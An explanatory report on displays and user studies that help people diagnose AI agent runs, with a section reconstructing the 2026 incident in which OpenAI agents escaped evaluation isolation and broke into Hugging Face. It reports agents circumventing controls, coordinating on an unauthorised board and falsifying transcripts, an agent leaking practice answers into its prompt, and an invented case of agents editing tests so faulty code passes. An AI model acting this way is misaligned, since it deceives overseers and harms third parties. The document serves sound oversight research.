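Four tools from 2026 are meant to make this search easier, and their designers have tested them with people. VibeTrace, the display in the web-page case, draws an agent's actions as a graph and shows revised runs as branches. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) combines a feed of actions with a chart of how long each took, a file browser and a console. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is for systems in which one agent directs several others. It summarises the work in three layers: the overall plan, the actions within it, and the operations that carry out each action. *TraceView* (Sajadi,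 Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) connects an agent's thoughts, actions and results with labelled arrows.

| Tool | Compared with | People | Measured result, tool against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard, the agent's own viewer | 8 | 93% against 80% correct; 90 s against 145 s per question |
| VibeTrace | native log of the coding agent OpenCode | 20 | 95% against 76% correct; 44.0 s against 99.7 s per question |
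| DiLLS | the same log entries in order of time | 12 | 3.67 against 2.25 failures reported in 20 minutes |
| TraceView | nothing | 5 | none, opinions only |

In the AgentGUI study, each participant answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in each interface. The runs came from two research tasks: training an image classifier and improving the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. Half started with AgentGUI, and nobody saw the same run twice.

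Zhao and colleagues tested the results in a way that suits small samples. They took the difference between the two interfaces for each person. If the interface made no difference, each of these eight values could just as easily have had the opposite sign, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The reported values correspond to these counts:

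accuracy: 8 / 256 = 0.031

time per question: 6 / 256 = 0.023

For questions about how the agent had spent its time, the count was 2, the lowest possible, so all eight people must have been faster with AgentGUI.

The gain in accuracy is less secure. One person scored only 50 percent with the dashboard, and the other seven averaged

(8 × 80 − 50) / 7 ≈ 84 percent

The study also measured people's ability to look things up more than their ability to diagnose a failure. Only two or three questions per run were about debugging, and the quiz told people where in the interface to find the relevant information. The time savings were statistically significant for questions about time and output files, but not for the debugging questions on their own.

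VibeTrace's test was closer to diagnosis. Its ten multiple-choice questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each of the 20 participants answered five questions with VibeTrace and five with the native log, giving 95 correct answers out of 100 with VibeTrace and 76 out of 100 with the log. Both differences in the table are statistically significant. However, participants chose from a set of possible answers and worked from excerpts the researchers had selected, whereas an operator with a wrong invoice has to search the whole run without a list of possible causes.

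The DiLLS study used the most realistic task. Twelve developers of multi-agent systems each diagnosed two failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs four others. They used DiLLS for one run and the chronological log for the other. They had 20 minutes per run and could report any number of failures. With DiLLS, they found more of every kind of failure that requires an overview of the run to spot, such as impractical plans and actions that the agents had skipped.

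But Sheng and colleagues had no answer key, so some of the extra failures may not have been real. They asked participants for evidence and measured agreement among the three people who examined each run with each display. All three reported 58 percent of the failures with DiLLS and 20 percent with the log. The higher agreement could mean that people were right more often, or that they had read the same labels, since DiLLS marks actions as failed and operations as making no progress.

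Those labels depend on the agents' own assessments. One participant noticed that an operation was labeled as progress even though the new plan had achieved no more than the old one. She checked the details and concluded that the agents had ignored some of their earlier results when judging progress. A less careful user might have trusted the label and looked for the fault elsewhere.

The other results from these studies are users' opinions. Users rated their confidence at 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy when people reviewed code with silent defects. AgentGUI users reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. Eight experts who used VibeTrace for coding tasks gave it an average usability score of 85.9 out of 100.

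The only evidence on TraceView is a survey of five computer science researchers who tried it. Their median rating for its efficiency compared with raw logs was 5 out of 5, but nobody timed them. Their median rating for whether they could interpret the graph without guessing was 4, though one person gave it 1. Participants wanted the boxes to contain short summaries instead of codes such as "T0" and "A0".

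TraceView's labels could still help locate where a run first went wrong. If a test fails and the agent draws the wrong conclusion, a user can label the link from the result to the next thought "misinterpretation". If the agent carries on as if the test had not failed, the label is "no influence". An operator could then filter the graph for these links. However, people have to assign the labels by hand, which is slow. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project in which researchers took months to complete a first round of labelling on 14,000 pairs from 120 runs.

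### Comparing runs at shared milestones

Two runs of the same task rarely match step by step. One agent may read three files and then write a script, while another searches the web for twenty steps before writing the same script. A display that aligns these two runs by step number compares unrelated actions.

*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) aligns runs by milestones, called "information nodes", that mark what the agents have found out or produced. For example, "Portfolio file read" is a node no matter how many attempts the agent needed or which tool it used.

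The software starts with the messages of the orchestrator, the agent that gives the others their instructions. It turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares neighbouring messages by the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is close to 1 when two messages mean nearly the same thing. When it falls below a set threshold, the software starts a new segment. Suppose an orchestrator sends four instructions in the billing task, and the threshold is 0.6:

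```
find prices stored in euros
                                   0.84
read the files that use them
                                   0.41   new segment
write a script to convert prices
                                   0.79
run the script
```

A language model then summarises each segment, for instance as "located the prices" or "converted the prices", and the software merges similar summaries from different runs into proposed nodes. The developer can rename, split, merge or delete these nodes before using them.

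InconLens draws the nodes from left to right and joins them with bands whose thickness shows the number of runs. Green bands are successful transitions, red bands are failures, and orange bands are failures the agents recovered from. Selecting a band opens a view with one row per run, where coloured blocks show its actions in order. A run that got stuck appears as a long row of the same colour.

In a case study, a developer examined five runs of a task to rebalance an investment portfolio. None had finished it, so she had no successful run to compare them with. But only some had obtained the market prices they needed, so she could compare the runs at that milestone. The runs that got stuck had kept returning to the same websites until a check that visitors were human blocked them. Other runs had switched to writing a script that fetched the prices. The developer suggested that the system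 should detect repeated visits that produce nothing and change its approach sooner.

She had helped to design InconLens, so this is a favourable case for the tool. Five other experts used it on the same runs and liked it, but Yan and colleagues did not compare it with another display. The tool uses a language model to check whether each run reached each node, and these checks can be wrong. When runs take very different routes, they may share too few milestones for the method to work.

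The reference run must also have succeeded for the right reason. In one run used to test AgentGUI, the agent had to write instructions that would help a model answer medical questions. The agent wrote the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, so the run scored 100 percent in practice but only 42 percent on the final test. In another run, the agent noticed it was doing the same thing and rewrote the instructions. That run scored 40 percent in practice and 45 percent on the test. An operator who chose the reference by practice score would have picked the first run.

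Even a good comparison of failed and successful runs can turn up coincidences. Suppose three runs fail and two succeed, and a certain command occurs in exactly the three that failed. If the command occurred in three of the five runs at random, the chance of this match would be 1 in 10. If fifty commands each occurred in three runs at random, about five would match by chance. The operator therefore needs a rerun to test whether a command found this way caused the failures.

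### Changing a step and running again

Gaia2, Meta's set of tests for agents, comes with an interface for such reruns. The agents work on a simulated phone with apps such as email, chat and calendar. The software timestamps and logs every event, whether it comes from the agent, the user or the simulation (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, *Gaia2*, 2026). A graph shows which scheduled events must finish before others can start. The developer can go back to an event, edit the agent's thought or tool call at that step, and replay the scenario from there.

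In one scenario, a user wants the agent to forward a password to his father as soon as his mother sends it. The agent has asked her for it by chat, but she replies by email. Suppose the agent fails because it keeps searching the chat. The developer could return to the moment the email arrived, change the next action to "open the email", and replay the run from there. If the agent then forwards the password, its only fault was not responding to the email notification. If it still fails, there is another fault later in the run.

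The developer could also edit the agent's reasoning, changing it to "the reply may come by email", and leave the agent to choose the action. If the agent still searches the chat, that piece of reasoning probably did not control its behaviour.

A single successful replay proves little, because a language model may act differently each time it runs. Suppose the agent, restarted from the same event with nothing changed, succeeds 40 percent of the time. One success after an edit is then unremarkable. The chance of five successes in five replays, if the edit had no effect, is

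0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

The developer should therefore replay several times with the change and several times without it. The interface should keep all of these branches and show the success rate of each group, so that the developer isn't tempted to stop at the first replay that works.

Timing can also differ between replays. Gaia2's simulated clock keeps running while the model generates a response, so if the response takes longer, the email may arrive at a different point in the agent's work. This makes the simulation more realistic, but a changed outcome may be due to the delay rather than the edit.

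Unlike a simulation, a real database or inbox usually can't return to an earlier state. If the billing operator replayed step 31 on the live price table, the script might multiply the converted prices by 100 again. The builder has to save copies of the files and data at intervals and run replays only on those copies. Replays also need harmless substitutes for tools that send emails or payments.

VibeTrace lets users fork a run by starting a new branch from an earlier step and keeping everything before it. One user had asked for a web app that suggested meals, but disliked the colours and style the agent chose. He forked the run just before the agent began building, which kept the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to agree the design with him first. The new design suited him better.

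Branching a run with an extra instruction is a good way to repair it, but a weaker way to diagnose it, because either the instruction or the second attempt could explain a success. When Yan and colleagues tested VibeTrace on benchmark problems, they restarted failed runs with a general hint to locate the root cause more carefully, and counted a run as corrected if it then passed. Some of those runs might have passed without the hint. An operator can identify the cause more reliably by changing one thing at a time.

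### Reconstructing the work of 1,200 agents

All these tools deal with one run or a few. In July 2026, investigators had to work out what more than a thousand agents had done together. During cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, agents had circumvented the controls that isolated them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models took part, but the main one was an internal OpenAI research model.

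Several organisations examined the records. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face published its own technical account (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also brought in METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. According to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the METR and Redwood report is 91.

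The longer report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), explains its methods in most detail. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They used two main records:

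| Record | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| over 70,000 messages and files from the board | what agents asked, told and assigned to each other | agents also communicated elsewhere |
| about 1,300 transcripts, one per agent run | each agent's actions and written reasoning | agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

The names on the messages were not enough to show who had done what, because agents had chosen their own. PHASEONE appeared often, and the investigators first took it for a phase of a large project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. Two agents with the same task had used it, one with a different ending, and it usually meant the later agent, which turned out to be a major coordinator.

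To estimate the coordinator's influence, METR counted the tasks that agents had assigned on the board. The coordinator had sent roughly 10 percent of them during its active periods. But agents also passed tasks on, so the investigators took 30 transcripts at random and traced where each agent's work had come from. Nine of the 30 agents (30 percent) had at some point received a task that led back to the coordinator, though with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be from about 17 to 48 percent.

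The timestamps are also estimates. METR reconstructed them and warns that they may contain small errors. Such errors hardly affect a chart of messages per hour, but they could reverse the order of two messages sent a few seconds apart, making an answer appear before its question.

Some falsified entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The investigators found such entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. At that rate, about 90 of the 1,300 transcripts would contain at least one. A timeline built only from transcripts would present these entries as fact, so investigators also need records that the agents cannot alter.

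In July, Fortune described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to their test. A month later, after reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Both purposes could produce similar actions, so a log of actions alone may not show which one the agents had.

The investigators don't know why many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, including a large share of two batches that had started at different times. The records lack a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, but outsiders can't check this against the transcripts.

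Even which departure appears first depends on where the record begins. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Agents created the main message board on the evening of 8 July, about five hours after a less used one. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI's own inquiry traced the behaviour to more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. A timeline that started on 7 July would have left out this earlier activity and made 8 July look like the beginning.

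The cause may lie even earlier, in how OpenAI trained the models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants these investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Lanes and summaries for a thousand agents

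With three agents, an operator can give each one a lane. With 1,200 agents and lanes 20 pixels high, the chart would be 24,000 pixels tall, or about 22 screens. The messages are no easier to read. At one every five seconds, 70,000 messages would take

70,000 × 5 / 3,600 ≈ 97 hours

The lanes therefore have to represent groups of agents or kinds of activity, and show counts instead of single events. METR did this by sorting the messages into categories and plotting how many of each the agents sent per hour. The chart shows the agents shifting from asking for help early on to exchanging information and ideas.

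But counts can hide the first departure. Suppose a company runs 1,200 billing agents, and some begin to edit the tests so that faulty code will pass:

| Hour | Agents active | Agents that ran the tests | Agents that edited the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 310 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 340 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,190 | 325 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,185 | 290 | 48 |
| 5 | 1,180 | 85 | 390 |
| 6 | 640 | 12 | 410 |

On a chart 100 pixels high, scaled to the maximum of 410, the single agent in hour 2 would be a quarter of a pixel tall, so the trouble would seem to begin in hour 4 or 5. But the operator needs to examine the agent from hour 2, because it may have told the others. The display should mark the first occurrence of each kind of activity separately, whatever the scale, and let the operator open that agent's lane.

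Coordinators should also have their own lanes, because many agents' actions depended on theirs. So should a small random sample of agents, like the 30 transcripts the investigators traced, because an operator who looks only at the busiest agents will not learn what an ordinary one did.

Operators need different groupings to find different problems. In the table, the number of active agents nearly halves in hour 6. If the lanes group agents by project, every project shrinks at once and the reason is unclear. Grouping the same agents by start time or by machine might show that one machine had failed. The operator should be able to regroup the lanes without losing their place on the time axis. Agents can also move between projects, so group membership must be able to change over time.

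Tracing dependencies also becomes harder, because the cause of one agent's action may be in another agent's transcript. A shared board records who sent each message, but it may not record which agents read it. Builders should give each message an identifier and record which agents opened it and when. Otherwise the operator can see that 390 agents began editing tests after a message was posted, but not whether they had read it.

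Nobody can do all this sorting by hand. METR delegated much of its analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable", and estimates that it spent about $400,000 in computing credits. Its classifier was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. The investigators therefore merged the two categories, so the chart can no longer show which kind of attempt came first.

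Rare events suffer most from automatic sorting. Suppose 50 of the 70,000 messages are of a kind that matters, and a classifier finds 45 of them but also picks out 1 percent of the others by mistake. That adds about 700 false alarms, so the share of selected messages that really matter is

45 / (45 + 700) ≈ 6 percent

A lane based on this classifier would show mostly false alarms, even though the classifier is right about 99 percent of the time. As with grouped events, each count should open to show the messages behind it. People should also check random samples from every category, including the messages the classifier marked unimportant, because the five it missed will be among them.

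Written summaries can also obscure important details. "The agents attacked Hugging Face" leaves out the roughly 500 agents on the board that didn't, which might help explain why the others did. A summariser that mistook the coordinator, PHASEONE, for a stage of the project could describe that stage fluently and never mention the coordinator. A summary should therefore say how many agents each statement applies to, list the names and terms whose meaning the summariser guessed, and link to transcripts of agents that behaved differently.

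## Testing whether a display helps

A team that builds or buys a display has to test whether it helps its own operators, because their agents and faults will differ from those in published studies. Suppose the company that runs the billing agent is considering a timeline with an evidence column and wants to know whether it would help operators catch more faults when they review finished runs.

### Choosing the task and the baseline

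The team should start by choosing one of the operator's four tasks, because each needs a different test. For live monitoring, participants need a run in progress and other work to distract them. For catching up, they need an interruption long enough that they can't rely on memory. The billing team is testing the review of finished work, so its participants accept or reject complete runs.

Before the first session, the team should write down what result would justify adopting the display. For example, it might require at least 15 more faults caught per 100 faulty runs, with no more than 5 extra rejections per 100 sound runs. The team should also decide beforehand how to score unclear answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues realised only while running their second study that "insufficient information" was a valid answer to some of their tasks.

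The baseline should be the best version of what operators use now. If they normally search the log and query the price database, they must be able to do both in the test. The new display also shows query results, so the baseline should include the same results as plain text. Otherwise the team can't tell whether a gain came from the layout or from the extra information.

Zhao and colleagues took some of these precautions with AgentGUI. Both interfaces gave access to the same categories of information, and participants had five minutes to explore each. The study of *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension, used the same task instructions, timer and judgement form in both conditions. Participants in every condition should also get the same briefing. In two online experiments, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found that people's ability to detect errors depended both on what they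 learned before the task and on how the display presented information during it.

### Planting faults among sound runs

The team needs runs whose quality it already knows. It can collect runs that someone has checked thoroughly, then create faulty ones by changing the conditions, for instance by supplying a conversion script that skips some prices, and running the agent again. Rerunning the agent is safer than editing a finished trace, because an edit may leave a contradiction that reveals the fault.

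For each fault, the team should record where it starts and what evidence would reveal it, because the test measures guessing if participants can't get that evidence. In one of the coding tasks used by Dissanayake and colleagues, a function built attendance lists for gym classes but dropped anyone who attended more than one class. Checking one member into two classes would reveal the defect.

Existing collections of agent traces can supply faults, or at least a way to describe them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) provides 1,259 traces of agents doing web and office tasks, with 1,403 annotated errors. The annotations record when each error began, whether the agent visibly recognised it and whether it recovered. The team should score faults that the agent repaired separately, since the finished work may be sound.

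Each operator should judge half the runs with each display and never see the same run twice. Half the operators should start with the new display and half with the old one, and each run should appear equally often in each display. The team shouldn't tell operators how many runs are faulty.

Testers should ask for participants' opinions last. Participants in the first CHEX test noticed fewer changes than they had expected to, and St. John and Smallman report that they also underestimated how much automatic detection would help. In the study of *HANSEL* (2026), a tool for checking web agents, participants accepted or revised each answer, then rated their confidence and effort, and gave their views of the interfaces only after all eight tasks. In the *Atlas* (2026) survey, people were asked which interface better helped them tell what the agent decided and why. Such answers can guide a redesign,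 but they can't show whether people were right about what the agent decided.

### Seven measures

| Measure | How to take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | share of faulty runs that operators reject for the right reason | whether people have simply become readier to reject |
| Sound work wrongly rejected | share of sound runs that operators reject | how much time each rejection wastes |
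| Time to detect | time from when the evidence is available to the operator's report | faults that nobody finds |
| Quality of the correction | check that the repair removed the fault and broke nothing else | how much of the result is due to the operator's skill |
| Situation-awareness probes | pause the task and ask what changed, what it means and what will follow | whether the operator would have looked unprompted |
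| Workload | NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens | whether low effort means that people have stopped checking |
| Confidence when right and when wrong | rating after each judgement, averaged separately for right and wrong ones | whether people act on their doubts |

Average detection times can mislead because they include only the faults that people caught. Suppose operators catch five easy faults with the old log, in 60 seconds each. With the new display they catch the same five in 50 seconds each, plus three hard ones in 200 seconds each. The new average is

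(5 × 50 + 3 × 200) / 8 ≈ 106 seconds

The display looks slower, although people using it were faster on every fault that both groups caught. The team should compare times on the same faults, or report what share of all faults people had caught after one minute, two minutes and so on.

The team should score detection and correction separately, because an operator may recognise a fault but repair it badly. For example, the billing operator could notice the fault and convert the remaining 445 prices, but leave the abandoned checkout edits in place.

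Confidence ratings are useful only if they fall when people are wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. A team could ask for both ratings and compare each person's answers with that person's average.

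Time spent looking at a display is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Yan and colleagues tracked cursor movements and found that six of eight expert users spent most of their time in VibeTrace's trace panel, but they may have done so because the panel was useful or because it was hard to understand.

### Why accuracy can rise without more faults caught

Overall accuracy counts both rejecting faulty work and accepting sound work. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell the two apart from how readily they reject work. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people who check AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

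Let H be the share of faulty runs that operators reject and F the share of sound runs that they reject. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well operators distinguish faulty runs from sound ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a fault they need before they reject a run. A lower value means they reject more readily:

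c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

In this invented test, operators judge 100 faulty and 100 sound runs with each of three displays:

| | Current log | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs caught | 54 | 54 | 70 |
| Sound runs wrongly rejected | 20 | 8 | 34 |
| Overall accuracy | 67% | 73% | 68% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.94 | 1.51 | 0.94 |
| Criterion, c | 0.37 | 0.65 | −0.06 |

Display A has the best accuracy and sensitivity, but operators catch no more faults with it than with the log. The whole gain comes from 12 fewer wrong rejections. That helps if the company wastes a lot of time redoing good work, but it won't reduce the number of wrong invoices. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' combined interface had a similar result on a smaller scale.

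With display B, operators catch 16 more faults, but their sensitivity is the same as with the log. They have become more suspicious, and the company might get the same effect by telling them to be stricter with the log they already have.

The proportion of faulty runs also matters. In the test, where half the runs were faulty, operators wrongly rejected, on average, fewer than one extra sound run for each extra fault they caught with display B rather than the log. If only 50 of every 1,000 runs are faulty in real use, operators would catch 0.16 × 50 = 8 more faults with display B than with the log but wrongly reject 0.14 × 950 = 133 more sound runs, or about 17 for each extra fault. That may be worthwhile if a missed fault means overcharging thousands of customers.

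*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large shift of this kind, but in language models rather than human reviewers. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. When the reviews didn't identify the restaurant, adding a detailed account of the steps behind each recommendation lowered accuracy from 80 to 70 percent. The models still caught nearly every error, but they rejected 60 percent of the correct recommendations, up from 39 percent. Because d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.66, it would be wrong to conclude from the drop in accuracy that they had become worse at telling good recommendations from bad.

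In a small test, a rate may be exactly 0 or 100 percent, which makes z infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of runs, so 0 out of 24 becomes 0.5 / 25 = 2 percent. With so few judgements, d′ is very uncertain, and the team should always report the counts as well.

### Looking up a fact and noticing a fault

In the cooling example where the controller stayed in HOLD, a tester might ask, "When did the controller last change mode?" Most people could find the answer on the timeline, but they would already know from the question that the mode matters. An operator on watch would have to work that out alone.

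*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) draws a related distinction between whether the right information is available to the people overseeing a system and whether they detect it. A directed question mainly tests whether the information is available. AgentGUI's quiz used directed questions, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it measures comprehension and "information lookup".

To test whether operators notice a fault, the billing team should ask only whether they would accept the run, and why. It can ask directed questions afterwards to learn why people missed the fault. If an operator accepted the run but can find the 445 prices left in euros when asked how many there are, the display contained the evidence but didn't draw attention to it. If they still can't find them, the information is missing or too hard to reach. Situation-awareness probes also give hints, since a question about bay 2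 will make people watch it for the rest of the session. The team should vary the probes or save them for the end.

### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose operators catch 54 percent of faults with the current log, and the team wants to detect a rise to 75 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none (two-sided significance) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size (power). These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

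n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.248 + 0.188) / 0.0441 ≈ 78

A common variant, which uses the average of the two rates for part of the calculation, gives 81. The team therefore needs about 80 independent judgements of faulty runs with each display. With 24 per display, the number in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, the team would have only about a one in three chance of detecting this rise. To detect a smaller rise, from 54 to 64 percent, the team would need about 376 judgements per display.

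Reviewers also need to judge sound runs. If half the runs are faulty, getting 80 judgements of faulty runs takes 160 judgements in total, or about 13 hours of reviewing per display at five minutes each. If one in five is faulty, which is closer to real work, it takes 400 judgements and about 33 hours.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but a careful operator will tend to catch several faults and a careless one to miss several. If each person judges m faulty runs and the correlation between one person's judgements is ρ, the team should multiply the sample by

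1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person judges four faulty runs and the correlation is 0.2, this multiplier is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The team then needs 80 × 1.6 = 128 judgements per display, or 32 people per display if nobody uses both. If everyone uses both, the team can compare each person's results across the two displays, which usually reduces the number of people needed. The formula no longer applies then, so the team should estimate the sample size by simulating the test with pilot data.

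If all 32 people judge the same four faults, the team learns a lot about those four and little about others. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, some silent defects were far harder to catch than others, and the pilot hadn't revealed this difference. The team would have a better basis for a decision if a few people judged each of twenty different faults. The analysis should account for differences between people and between faults.

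A company with six operators can't reach these numbers. It can still watch where people get stuck and reject a display that makes them miss obvious faults. But it shouldn't treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that two displays are equally good.

### Flaws in published tests

The methods section usually shows whether a study used a weak baseline. The comparison may have been a raw log or chat window that operators wouldn't use by itself, or one group may have had search, screenshots or query results that the other lacked. Such a study may show only that some information is better than none.

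Tests that use hand-made annotations are often called "Wizard of Oz" tests, because researchers do by hand what the software would do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues disclosed that they used this method. It is a reasonable way to test a layout early on, but a study of a working product should report how often the product's labels and summaries are wrong.

Some faults, such as failed commands, usage limits and crashed tests, produce visible errors. If a paper's examples are of this kind, the display may only have to colour them red, as VibeTrace does with failed actions. A good result with such faults doesn't show that people would notice 445 wrong prices in a run with no error messages. Studies that include both kinds of fault should report results for each separately.

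Participants who helped to build a tool know where to look and may want it to succeed. The description of participants or the acknowledgements may show that they helped, for instance when the experts in a case study also took part in the design. Zhao and colleagues state that none of their participants was an author. When researchers describe their participants only as "experts" and don't say whether they helped to build the tool, readers should be cautious.

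A study's length shows whether it tested the display after weeks of use. Sessions with HANSEL took 60 to 70 minutes, including the tutorial. Yan and colleagues invited their experts to keep using VibeTrace in their own work, but reported examples from that use rather than a second measurement.

The billing team can find out whether a benefit lasts by repeating the test with new faults a month later. It can also mix a few faulty test runs into the normal review queue, as long as operators have agreed to this and the runs can't reach real customers. This check is closest to ordinary conditions because operators don't know which runs are tests and have other work to do.
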